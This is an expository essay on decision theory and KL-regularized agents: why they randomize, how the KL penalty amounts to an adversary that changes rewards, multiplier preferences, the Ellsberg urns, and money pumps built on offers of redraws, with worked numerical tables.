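| Agent | Chances of A, C and B when A's reward is 1 | When A's reward is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Penalized | 50.6%, 30.7%, 18.6% | 73.6%, 16.4%, 10.0% |
| KL-limited | 54.1%, 29.6%, 16.2% | 55.9%, 25.0%, 19.1% |
| Quantilizer | 48.7%, 48.7%, 2.5% | 48.7%, 48.7%, 2.5% |

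The quantilizer uses only the order of the rewards, so it doesn't react. The KL-limited agent reacts to their relative spacing. C's reward is now closer to B's than to A's, so the agent takes probability from C and gives some of it to B. Only the penalized agent responds to the absolute size of the rewards.

An observer who sees an agent choose A 73.1% of the time therefore learns which lottery it chose, but not whether it wanted to randomize. Changing the rewards gives more information, but a limit that loosens as the stakes rise can produce the same choices as a penalty. An agent with a KL limit of 0.111 when A is worth 1, and 0.328 when A is worth 2, chooses A 73.1% and then 88.1% of the time, as the penalized agent does. An agent gives better evidence that it wants to randomize when it turns down an available pure option, or pays to randomize, as some students did in the coin-flip experiments.

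### Other measures of divergence

KL divergence belongs to a family called f-divergences, which have the form

D(π‖π₀) = Σ π₀(x) f(π(x)/π₀(x)),

where f is convex and f(1) = 0. Setting f(t) = t log t gives KL divergence. If f is strictly convex, the term-by-term proof for KL still works, so expected reward minus a multiple of the divergence is strictly concave.

But such an agent need not randomize. The chi-squared divergence, f(t) = (t−1)², has a finite slope at zero, like the quadratic penalty. In the two-option example, a weight of λ gives the score p − λ(2p−1)². When λ is above 0.25, the score peaks at p = 1/2 + 1/(8λ), which is 73.1% when λ is about 0.541. When λ is 0.25 or less, the agent chooses A for certain.

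Total variation distance uses f(t) = |t−1|/2, which is convex but made of two straight pieces, so the score is not strictly concave. In the example, the distance is |p − 1/2| and the score is p − λ|p − 1/2|.

| Lottery | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A for certain | 0.750 | 0.500 | 0.000 |
| 73.1% A | 0.616 | 0.500 | 0.269 |
| Fair coin | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| B for certain | −0.250 | −0.500 | −1.000 |

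Above p = 1/2, each unit of probability moved to A adds 1 to the reward and λ to the penalty. If λ is below 1, the agent chooses A with certainty, and its ranking of lotteries over A and B satisfies independence. If λ is above 1, the agent stays at the reference and prefers the fair coin to A, which violates betweenness. If λ is exactly 1, every lottery that gives A at least a 50% chance ties with A. This also violates betweenness, which requires a mixture of A and B to rank below A.

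With more options, the agent can mix even when λ is below 1. It takes all the probability from every option whose reward is more than λ below the best, gives it to the best option, and leaves the rest at their reference probabilities. With C added and λ = 0.8, it moves all of B's probability to A but none of C's, so it chooses A two-thirds of the time and C one-third.

A limit on total variation behaves differently from a penalty on it. In the two-option example, an agent that maximizes expected reward while staying within a distance of 0.231 from the fair coin chooses A 73.1% of the time. No penalty weight makes that the only optimal choice. At λ = 1 it ties with every other lottery between the fair coin and A, and at any other weight some other lottery scores higher. A KL limit can be replaced with a KL penalty without changing behavior because J has only one maximizer.

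## An adversary who changes the rewards

In the running example, the KL-regularized agent turns down A, which is worth 1, for a mixture with an expected reward of 0.731. This makes sense if the agent doesn't trust its rewards. Ortega and Lee show that maximizing J is equivalent to playing a game against an imaginary adversary. The agent picks a policy, the adversary sees it and changes the rewards to hurt the agent, and then the agent draws an option from the policy.

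### How the penalty becomes an adversary

Let Δ(x) be the amount by which the adversary cuts the reward of option x, so that a negative Δ(x) is an increase. Then

J(π) = min over Δ of { Σ π(x) [r(x) − Δ(x)] + β log Σ π₀(x) exp(Δ(x)/β) }.

The first term is the agent's expected reward after the changes. The second is a penalty on the adversary for making them, which adds to the agent's total. If the adversary cuts every reward by the same amount, the second term rises by exactly that amount, so the adversary gains nothing.

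To prove the formula, take any Δ and let π_Δ be the distribution proportional to π₀(x) exp(Δ(x)/β). Writing out KL(π‖π_Δ) shows that the expression in braces equals

J(π) + β KL(π‖π_Δ).

KL divergence is never negative, so the expression is never below J(π). It equals J(π) when π_Δ = π, which happens when

Δ(x) = β log(π(x)/π₀(x)).

The adversary therefore lowers the rewards of options that the agent chooses more often than the reference does, and raises the rewards of those it chooses less often. The changed rewards are the same r′ that a fine-tuning program computes when it subtracts the KL penalty from the reward.

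*Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) describes the adversary by the changes it can make without penalty, those with Σ π₀(x) exp(Δ(x)/β) ≤ 1. In the example this means exp(Δ(A)) + exp(Δ(B)) ≤ 2, so the adversary can cut one reward only if it raises the other. To cut A by 0.380, it must raise B by at least 0.620. Those are its best changes against π\*, and they leave both options worth 0.620. Such indifference between the options a player mixes is a standard feature of equilibrium in game theory.

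If the agent always picks A, raising B does the agent no good. The adversary can raise B by 5 and cut A by 0.690, which leaves the agent with 0.310. Larger increases to B bring A's reward as close as the adversary likes to 0.307, the value of J for A with certainty. (For a pure option, the minimum is strictly a limit that the adversary never quite reaches.)

### Why mixing is a hedge

The next table fixes three of the free changes and shows the agent's expected reward under each.

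| Chance of A | Rewards stay at 1 and 0 | Both rewards become 0.620 | Rewards become 0.412 and 1.609 | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.000 | 0.620 | 0.412 | 0.307 |
| 90% | 0.900 | 0.620 | 0.532 | 0.532 |
| 73.1% | 0.731 | 0.620 | 0.734 | 0.620 |
| 50% | 0.500 | 0.620 | 1.011 | 0.500 |
| 0% | 0.000 | 0.620 | 1.609 | −0.693 |

For each fixed set of rewards, the value is linear in the probability of A, and J is the lowest of these values. A minimum of linear functions is always concave, which gives another proof that J is concave. A policy that chooses A with probability near 0 or 1 does very badly under some change in the rewards, while a mixture does moderately well under every change.

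The agent has no reason to mix if the rewards are fixed at the values in any one column. It should pick A when the rewards are 1 and 0, it should pick B when they are 0.412 and 1.609, and the choice doesn't matter when they are equal. Mixing helps only because the adversary responds to the policy, so it matters when the adversary moves.

| When the adversary moves | Agent's best policy | Value |
|---|---|---|
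| Before the agent picks a policy | Any | 0.620 |
| After the policy, before the draw | A with probability 73.1% | 0.620 |
| After the draw | A for certain | 0.307 |

An adversary that moves first does best by making the two rewards equal, and the agent then does equally well with A or B. An adversary that moves after the draw treats a drawn A the same way as a policy of always choosing A. A policy that picks A with probability p is then worth p − 0.693. This value is linear in p, so randomizing no longer helps and the agent's ranking satisfies independence.

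### Doubt about one's own utility

Fudenberg and colleagues use a similar game to explain why people randomize. A person expects utility u(x) from item x but actually receives u(x) + ε(x), where ε(x) is a taste shock of unknown size. The person evaluates each set of choice probabilities p as if Nature chose the shocks to minimize

Σ p(x) [u(x) + ε(x)] + Σ φ(ε(x)),

where φ is a convex cost that Nature pays to keep the shocks low. Economists call this attitude ambiguity aversion: the person has no probabilities for the shocks and prepares for bad ones.

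Fudenberg and colleagues prove that additive perturbed utility and this game describe the same choices. Each cost function c in their original model corresponds to a cost φ for Nature. For the entropy bonus, φ(ε) = β exp(−ε/β), and Nature's best shock is −β log p(x). With β = 1, the shock is 0.693 for an item the person picks half the time and 4.605 for one picked 1% of the time. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that the shocks could represent regret, because they are largest for the items the person is least likely to pick.

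This also explains why some strictly concave objectives never lead to mixing. For the quadratic penalty with η = 1/4, Nature's best shock lowers each option's utility by half its probability. Against someone who always picks A, Nature lowers A from 1 to 0.5 and leaves B at 0, so A is still better. Nature cannot make the neglected option attractive. With an entropy bonus, Nature can raise a neglected option's utility without limit, so the person always gives that option some probability.

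The account fits the experiment with repeated questions, where students usually said they didn't know which lottery was best. It fits less well when the options are sure amounts of money, because a person may doubt whether they would prefer a gamble to a safe amount, but not whether they would prefer 103 tokens to 98. Yet the adversary in J can make the smaller amount the better one, as in the column with rewards of 0.412 and 1.609.

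Cautious expected utility avoids this problem because all of its utility functions assign higher utility to more money. Similarly requiring the adversary to keep A at least as good as B would help here. The most it could do against A for certain would then be to make A and B equal at 0.620. A for certain would be as good as π\*, so the agent would have no reason to turn it down.

### Robustness in reinforcement learning

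Researchers in reinforcement learning had long suspected that an entropy bonus makes agents robust to changes in their environment. Eysenbach and Levine (2021) prove a version of this in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*. For any policy that gives every action positive probability, the entropy-regularized objective equals the policy's expected reward under the worst reward function in a certain set.

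They prove a weaker result for changes in how the environment responds to actions. The agent must then train on a different, more pessimistic reward, and the entropy-regularized objective gives only a lower bound on the worst case. They also find that the agent is robust only if the entropy bonus is fairly large.

In one of their experiments, two agents learned to push a puck to a goal, and the researchers then put an obstacle in the way. The agent trained with an entropy bonus used many routes and often got past the obstacle. The agent trained without one always used the same route and almost always hit the obstacle. Using many routes helps in the worst case. If there were ten equally good routes and the obstacle blocked one at random, an agent that always used the same route and an agent that chose at random would each fail 10% of the time on average. But if the obstacle blocked the first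 agent's route, that agent would fail every time, while the second would still fail 10% of the time.

Brekelmans and colleagues point out a problem with using the entropy bonus for these guarantees. Without a reference, the free changes in the example must satisfy exp(Δ(A)) + exp(Δ(B)) ≤ 1. Leaving the rewards alone gives a total of 2, so the adversary cannot do that and must raise both rewards. The agent's policy is then guaranteed at least 1.313 under the raised rewards, but it gets 0.731 under the real ones. Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge that the guarantee does not cover the reward function used in training.

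With a KL penalty, the guarantee does cover the original rewards. An agent using π\* gets at least 0.620 under every free change, including no change at all. Increasing β allows the adversary to make larger changes, since the most it can cut A by is β log 2. With the entropy version, increasing β instead shrinks the set of rewards that the guarantee covers, which Brekelmans and colleagues consider an unsatisfying conclusion. But stronger protection comes with a lower guarantee:

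| β | Largest free cut to A | Guaranteed reward under π\* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.069 | 0.931 |
| 1 | 0.693 | 0.620 |
| 10 | 6.931 | 0.512 |

Brekelmans and colleagues also calculated the adversary's changes in a small grid world, where the agent gets 5 for reaching a pill and loses 1 for stepping in water. When the agent is next to the pill, the adversary lowers the reward for moving towards it and raises the reward for moving towards the water.

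That balance between cuts and increases limits how useful the guarantee is in practice. Suppose a reward model gives A a reward of 1 when its true value is 0.5, and is right about B. Only A's reward falls, with no increase to offset it, so the guarantee drops by log((e^0.5 + 1)/2) ≈ 0.281, from 0.620 to 0.339. The agent gets 0.366, while always choosing A would have given it 0.5. Mixing does better than always choosing A only if the errors are large enough to make B better than A.

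*Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) extends the link to convex penalties in general. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) works in the opposite direction, deriving the penalty that protects against a given set of possible rewards.

### Does the adversary remove the violation?

The game gives every lottery the same score as J, so the agent's ranking still violates independence, but the game also explains why. The original violation compared a coin toss between A and A with one between B and A. Both include a half chance of A. In the first toss the agent always gets A, and the adversary cuts A's reward to 0.307. The second toss matches the reference distribution, so the adversary does best by leaving the rewards alone, and the same half chance of A earns a reward of 1.

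An adversary who sees the probabilities before changing the rewards undermines the usual defence of independence, because giving B some chance of being drawn protects A's reward even when the agent draws A.

Describing the outcomes in more detail restores independence. If "A with a reward of 1" and "A with a reward of 0.307" count as different outcomes, the agent ranks lotteries over them by expected reward, as the axioms require. But it can never choose "A with a reward of 1" for certain, because the adversary would respond by changing the reward. The axioms then don't constrain its choices among A, B and their mixtures, which are all an observer sees.

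This description is the natural one when there is a real opponent. A soccer player who varies the direction of penalty kicks doesn't violate independence, because the goalkeeper would respond to a player who always aimed left. The KL-regularized agent has no such opponent. If its rewards are correct, it gives up 0.269 of expected reward for protection it doesn't need.

A reward model's errors are usually fixed before the policy is trained, so, unlike the adversary, they don't respond to the policy. A developer who could assign a probability to each possible error could average the rewards over those errors, and some pure option would be optimal. The adversary is a better model of the errors when the developer can't assign those probabilities and wants a worst-case guarantee.

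### Penalizing nature's distribution

In economics, a KL penalty can describe an agent whose preferences do satisfy independence. Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed multiplier preferences for people who have a best guess q about the probabilities of events but don't fully trust it. Such a person values a bet at

min over p of { Σ p(s) u(s) + θ KL(p‖q) },

where u(s) is the bet's utility in state s and θ > 0 measures trust in the guess. Nature chooses p to make the bet look bad, but pays for moving away from q. The method that gave π\* also solves this problem. Nature's best choice is proportional to q(s) exp(−u(s)/θ), and the bet's value is

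−θ log Σ q(s) exp(−u(s)/θ).

If θ = 1 and a bet pays 1 or 0 with equal probability under q, nature lowers the chance of winning from 50% to 26.9%. The expected utility is 0.269 and the penalty is 0.111, so the bet is worth 0.380.

The sum inside the logarithm is linear in q, and the value falls as that sum rises. So the agent ranks distributions q as an expected-utility maximizer with utility −exp(−u/θ) would, and the ranking satisfies independence. Strzalecki (2011) notes in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences* that someone who sees only the agent's bets on uncertain events can't tell it from an ordinary expected-utility maximizer who is more averse to risk.

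Strzalecki also shows that KL divergence is the only penalty with this property. In a broad family of preferences where nature picks p subject to a penalty, the multiplier preferences, which use KL divergence, are exactly the members that satisfy the sure-thing principle, provided at least three separate events are possible. This principle, due to the statistician Leonard Savage, is the counterpart of independence for bets on events. It says that if two bets pay the same when an event does not occur, what they pay in that case should not affect the choice between them.

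Replacing the penalty with a limit also violates independence. Suppose nature can choose any p within a KL divergence of 0.111 from q, without penalty. If q gives a utility of 0.5 for certain, nature can change nothing and the value is 0.500. If q gives a utility of 1 with probability 72.3% and 0 otherwise, nature can lower the chance of winning to 50%, so the value is also 0.500. But an equal mixture of the two has a value of 0.451, which violates betweenness. This reverses the result for the agent's own choice of policy, where a limit preserved independence and a penalty broke it.

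### Two urns

Multiplier preferences still violate independence when the agent faces both known and unknown probabilities. Strzalecki illustrates this with a problem from Daniel Ellsberg. One urn contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions, and another contains 50 of each. Within each urn, most people don't care which color they bet on, but they would rather bet on the urn with known proportions.

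Suppose winning has utility 1, losing has utility 0 and θ = 1. A bet on the known urn is worth 0.5, because nature can't change that urn's probabilities. A bet on either color from the unknown urn is worth 0.380. Suppose instead that a fair coin decides which color the agent bets on in the unknown urn. The agent then has a one-half chance of winning whichever ball is drawn, so nature can't lower the bet's value below 0.5. The agent prefers this mixture to either bet alone, just as the KL-regularized agent prefers a coin toss between A and B to either option.

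The agent follows expected utility among lotteries with known probabilities and among bets on the urn whose proportions are unknown. It violates independence only when a mixture combines the two kinds of uncertainty so that one hedges the other.

### Choosing a reference distribution

The KL-regularized agent itself satisfies independence if it ranks reference distributions instead of policies. With reference π₀, the most it can score is

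β log Σ π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β).

This increases with the sum, which is linear in π₀. A developer choosing which of several starting models to fine-tune, with the same reward and β for each, should therefore rank them by the expected value of exp(r/β) to get the highest attainable J. This is how an expected-utility maximizer with utility exp(r/β) would rank them. This developer favors risk. At β = 1, the highest attainable J is 0.620 for a starting model that gives A half the time and B half the time, but only 0.5 for one that always gives a completion with reward 0.5.

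Replacing β with −θ turns this formula into the multiplier value. Ortega and Lee treat the two as a single rule in which the sign of the parameter determines whether the environment is cooperative or adversarial. A positive parameter shifts the distribution towards good outcomes, and a negative one shifts it towards bad outcomes.

The next table gives three values for the same lottery over A and B, with β = θ = 1.

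| Chance of A | J, as a policy with a uniform reference | Best J, as the reference | Multiplier value, as nature's reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.307 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 75% | 0.619 | 0.828 | 0.643 |
| 50% | 0.500 | 0.620 | 0.380 |
| 25% | 0.119 | 0.357 | 0.172 |
| 0% | −0.693 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

All three columns are nonlinear in the chance of A, but a mixture ranks above both A and B only in the first. In the other two, the distribution the agent ranks is the reference in the KL term, and the term's other distribution has already adjusted to it.

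The result depends on that adjustment. If the policy stays fixed at a fair coin while the agent ranks references, a reference that is certain of A or certain of B makes the penalty infinite, while a uniform reference gives a score of 0.500, so the agent again strictly prefers the mixture. Whether a KL term breaks independence therefore depends on which distribution the agent is ranking and whether the other one can change in response.

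## An agent offered a second draw

In arguing for independence, Hammond warned of a trader who charges an agent for changing its mind after a coin lands. The KL-regularized agent in the running example seems vulnerable to such a trader. Before the draw, its best policy, π\*, scores 0.620. If the agent applies J again after the draw, it scores only 0.307 if it drew A and −0.693 if it drew B, so in either case it would rather draw again.

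### The price of a new draw

The most the agent will pay is the difference between the two scores. A pure option x falls short of π\* by −β log π\*(x), so the agent will pay up to 0.313 to exchange A for a new draw and up to 1.313 to exchange B. It holds A 73.1% of the time, so the average is

0.731 × 0.313 + 0.269 × 1.313 ≈ 0.582.

For any rewards and reference, this average is −β Σ π\*(x) log π\*(x), which is β times the entropy of π\*.

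The new draw leaves the agent with a pure option again, so the trader can repeat the offer. After ten rounds the agent has paid about 5.82 on average, almost six times the difference in reward between A and B, and its chance of holding A is still 73.1%.

Each trade at the full price lowers the agent's expected reward, net of payment, by 0.582. If it gives up A, its expected reward falls from 1 to 0.731 and it pays 0.313. If it gives up B, its expected reward rises from 0 to 0.731, but it pays 1.313, which is more than the 1 it would gain by getting A for certain.

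A trader who can't see what the agent holds has to charge a single price. If that price is just under 0.313, the agent accepts every time. At a higher price, it stops trading as soon as it draws A.

| β | π\*(A) | Pays to give up A | Pays to give up B | Average per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 0.000005 | 1.000005 | 0.00005 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.313 | 1.313 | 0.582 |
| 10 | 52.5% | 6.44 | 7.44 | 6.92 |

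With a light penalty, the trader earns almost nothing, because the agent nearly always draws A and then has little reason to trade.

The calculation makes three assumptions:

- Payments subtract from reward, so a price of 0.313 lowers the agent's score by 0.313.
- The agent re-evaluates after each draw. It scores the option it holds as if its policy were always to choose that option, and it keeps the same reference.
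- The agent doesn't foresee the sequence. Each time, it expects to keep whatever it draws next.

These are assumptions about an agent that uses J to make its own decisions. A language model fine-tuned with J need not be one.

### An agent that looks ahead

Suppose the trader announces that there will be exactly ten offers of a new draw, at 0.31 each. The agent will accept the tenth offer regardless of which option it holds, because a new draw minus the price is worth 0.310 and A is worth 0.307. Its earlier draws therefore don't affect which option it ends up with. An agent that works this out declines the first nine offers and pays 0.31 in total, while an agent that doesn't look ahead accepts all ten and pays 3.10.

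This agent predicts its own later choices and plans around them, which decision theorists call sophisticated choice. The forum essay *On The Independence Axiom* originally claimed that sophisticated choice protects an agent from money pumps. Elliott Thornley objected in the comments that, on the usual definition, a money pump is any case where an agent that knows what offers are coming still ends up paying for something it could have kept for free, and the essay's author accepted the correction. The case above meets this definition, because the agent could have kept its original draw from π\* for free.

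A trader can also charge this agent for withdrawing a free offer. Suppose the agent is about to draw from π\*, and the trader promises to exchange B for A at no charge if B comes up. The agent knows it would accept, because A scores higher than B. It would then always end up with A, which scores only 0.307, so it will pay up to 0.313 now to have the promise withdrawn. This is the standard money pump against violations of independence, and it works on an agent that foresees everything.

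The loss is limited, though, because the trader can collect a second time on the same choice only by making an offer the agent did not expect. One commenter on the essay points out that a trader could pump any agent that keeps being wrong about what comes next. The unlimited loss of 0.582 a round therefore comes partly from poor foresight. The loss of 0.31 doesn't depend on poor foresight, and the agent could suffer it again every time it faces a new choice between A and B.

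### Risks the agent has already borne

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, challenges the assumption that the agent should re-evaluate its position as if the draw had never happened. He argues that an agent whose preferences are nonlinear in the probabilities need not ignore the risks it has already borne, even when the bad outcome did not occur.

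His example is a mother with one indivisible treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either of them outright. Abigail wins the toss. If the mother now compared giving Abigail the treat with tossing a coin, as she did at the start, she would toss again. She would do so after every toss, and neither child would ever get the treat. Instead she gives it to Abigail, since Benjamin has already had his chance.

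On this view, a KL-regularized agent that has drawn A still counts the 26.9% chance of B that it accepted before the draw. It evaluates its outcome as "A, drawn from π\*", which still scores 0.620, so a new draw would not raise its score.

In *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, Bradley and Stefánsson explain why a second toss would not be fairer. If the mother tosses again only when Abigail wins, the children no longer have equal chances, because Benjamin's overall chance rises to three-quarters and Abigail's falls to one-quarter.

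The same thing happens to the KL-regularized agent if it redraws after only one of the two results. The next table shows the scores of four plans before the first draw, calculated by applying J to the final chance of A. The last column shows each score minus the average payment at the full prices of 0.313 and 1.313.

| Plan | Final chance of A | J | J less payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep whatever it draws | 73.1% | 0.620 | 0.620 |
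| Redraw once if it draws A | 53.4% | 0.532 | 0.303 |
| Redraw once if it draws B | 92.8% | 0.494 | 0.141 |
| Redraw once in either case | 73.1% | 0.620 | 0.038 |

Redrawing in both cases leaves the probabilities unchanged, just as a mother who always tossed a coin twice would still give each child an even chance. The agent has no objection to this plan if it is free, but no reason to pay for it. At the trader's prices, it is the worst of the four plans, and the agent carries it out if it re-evaluates after the draw.

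The best objection to Machina's example is that the mother cares about more than who gets the treat. "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" is a better outcome for her than "Abigail gets the treat because her mother picked her". Once the outcomes include fairness, her preferences satisfy independence, and she has an ordinary reason to stop after one toss. The example then does not justify counting risks that came to nothing in general. *On The Independence Axiom* replies that redescribing outcomes in this way makes the axiom impossible to violate. That may be a fair complaint about the axiom, but the KL-regularized agent has no second child to be fair to, so it needs some other reason why A should be worth more to an agent that might have drawn B.

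An agent that mixes as a hedge against an adversary has such a reason. The adversary has already responded to π\* by changing both rewards to 0.620, so once the agent has drawn A, keeping it and drawing again are both worth 0.620. The agent would give up 0.313 for a new draw only if the adversary could see the first draw and change the rewards again. So a developer who uses the penalty to guard against fixed errors in a reward model has no reason to want a second draw.

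Bradley and Stefánsson's defence also depends on the agent's reasons. They argue that a chance benefits the person who receives it even if that person loses, so giving the treat to anyone other than the winner would destroy something of value. They don't extend this defence to people who prefer bets with known probabilities. Learning more about an urn can change how uncertain a bet is, and Bradley and Stefánsson see no lasting benefit in keeping to a plan made before that information arrived.

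### Keeping to the plan

Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice, set out in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), requires no reason of this kind. A resolute agent keeps to the plan that was best at the start. In the example, that plan is to keep whatever it draws, so the agent declines every offer of a new draw and pays nothing.

A resolute agent that draws B must also refuse if the trader offers to exchange it for A at no charge. Accepting would mean following a plan that always ends in A, which scores 0.307, while keeping whatever it draws scores 0.620. But by refusing, the agent keeps a reward of 0 when it could have a reward of 1, and nothing it does now can affect the draw it has already made.

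The case for judging each decision by its future consequences alone is most persuasive here. A commenter on *On The Independence Axiom* argues that an agent that ignores this principle passes up an available choice that would satisfy its own preferences better. The commenter adds that money pumps are bad for the same reason, so it is odd to give up the principle to avoid them.

Thornley adds a dilemma from the philosophical literature. When the time comes to keep B, either the agent prefers A and acts against its own preference, which seems irrational, or it has changed its preferences to suit the plan. Changing its preferences avoids the loss, but doesn't defend the preferences it started with.

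The essay's author replies that an agent can escape the dilemma if its preferences were always about the whole course of events. Such an agent wants the same thing at every stage, so it never has to overrule itself. This reply suits the KL-regularized agent quite well, since J scores policies. The 0.307 is the score of the policy that always chooses A, and an agent that drew A from π\* was following π\* instead.

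However, this reply lets two agents with the same holdings and the same options choose differently. Suppose both hold A and are offered a new draw for 0.31. One drew A from π\* and declines. The other got A by a policy of always choosing it, has a chance to revise that policy, and accepts. The agents differ only in what might have happened to them earlier, so someone who thinks choices should depend only on what can still happen will find at least one of these decisions unjustified.

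Whether this matters depends on why the agent has a KL term. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) argues that the case against such agents fails whichever way they value uncertain prospects. If an agent cares about the distribution for its own sake, its later behavior may serve that end. If it cares only about outcomes, it can avoid choices that would leave it worse off.

If a KL-regularized agent cares about the distribution for its own sake, it values facing a draw more than holding a settled option. It then gets something it values for the reward it gives up, even at 0.582 a round, though few people would want to build such an agent. If the KL term is only a means to higher reward, giving up the full 0.582 for a new draw lowers the agent's expected reward by that amount and brings no benefit, so the agent should refuse. This argument is convincing for offers of a new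 draw, but less so for the free exchange of B for A, which an agent that cares only about its reward would accept.

### A penalty charged before the draw

A designer can avoid the problem by applying the penalty once, when the agent commits to a policy. After the draw, the agent values its outcome by reward alone, so A is worth 1 and B is worth 0. It has no reason to give up A, because a new draw from π\* has an expected reward of 0.731. If it holds B, it will sacrifice up to 0.731 in reward for a new draw that carries no further penalty. Any agent that maximized expected reward would do the same.

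The objection is that the penalty may then fail to keep the agent near a fair coin, which was the designer's aim. If the penalty applies only to the first draw and the agent has ten chances to redraw, it keeps trying for A and ends up with B less than once in a million times. A penalty meant to govern what the agent finally does must also cover the redraws, and the agent must then have some way of keeping to its plan.

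In the next table, each agent receives the ten offers at 0.31. The agent whose penalty comes before the draw learns of the offers only after choosing its policy.

| Agent | Response | Average total payment |
|---|---|---|
| Applies J to what it holds, without looking ahead | Accepts every offer | 3.10 |
| Applies J to what it holds, looking ahead | Accepts only the tenth | 0.31 |
| Applies J to its whole plan and keeps to it | Declines every offer | 0 |
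| Pays the penalty before the draw, then values options by reward | Accepts until it holds A | 0.11 |

Only the agents that apply J to what they hold are exploitable. The agent that incurs its penalty before the draw also pays the trader, but its expected reward after payments rises from 0.731 to 0.886. The agent that keeps to its plan loses nothing to the trader, even though its ranking of policies still violates independence. Violating independence is therefore not enough to make a KL-regularized agent exploitable. The agent must also score the result of its own draw as a new policy.
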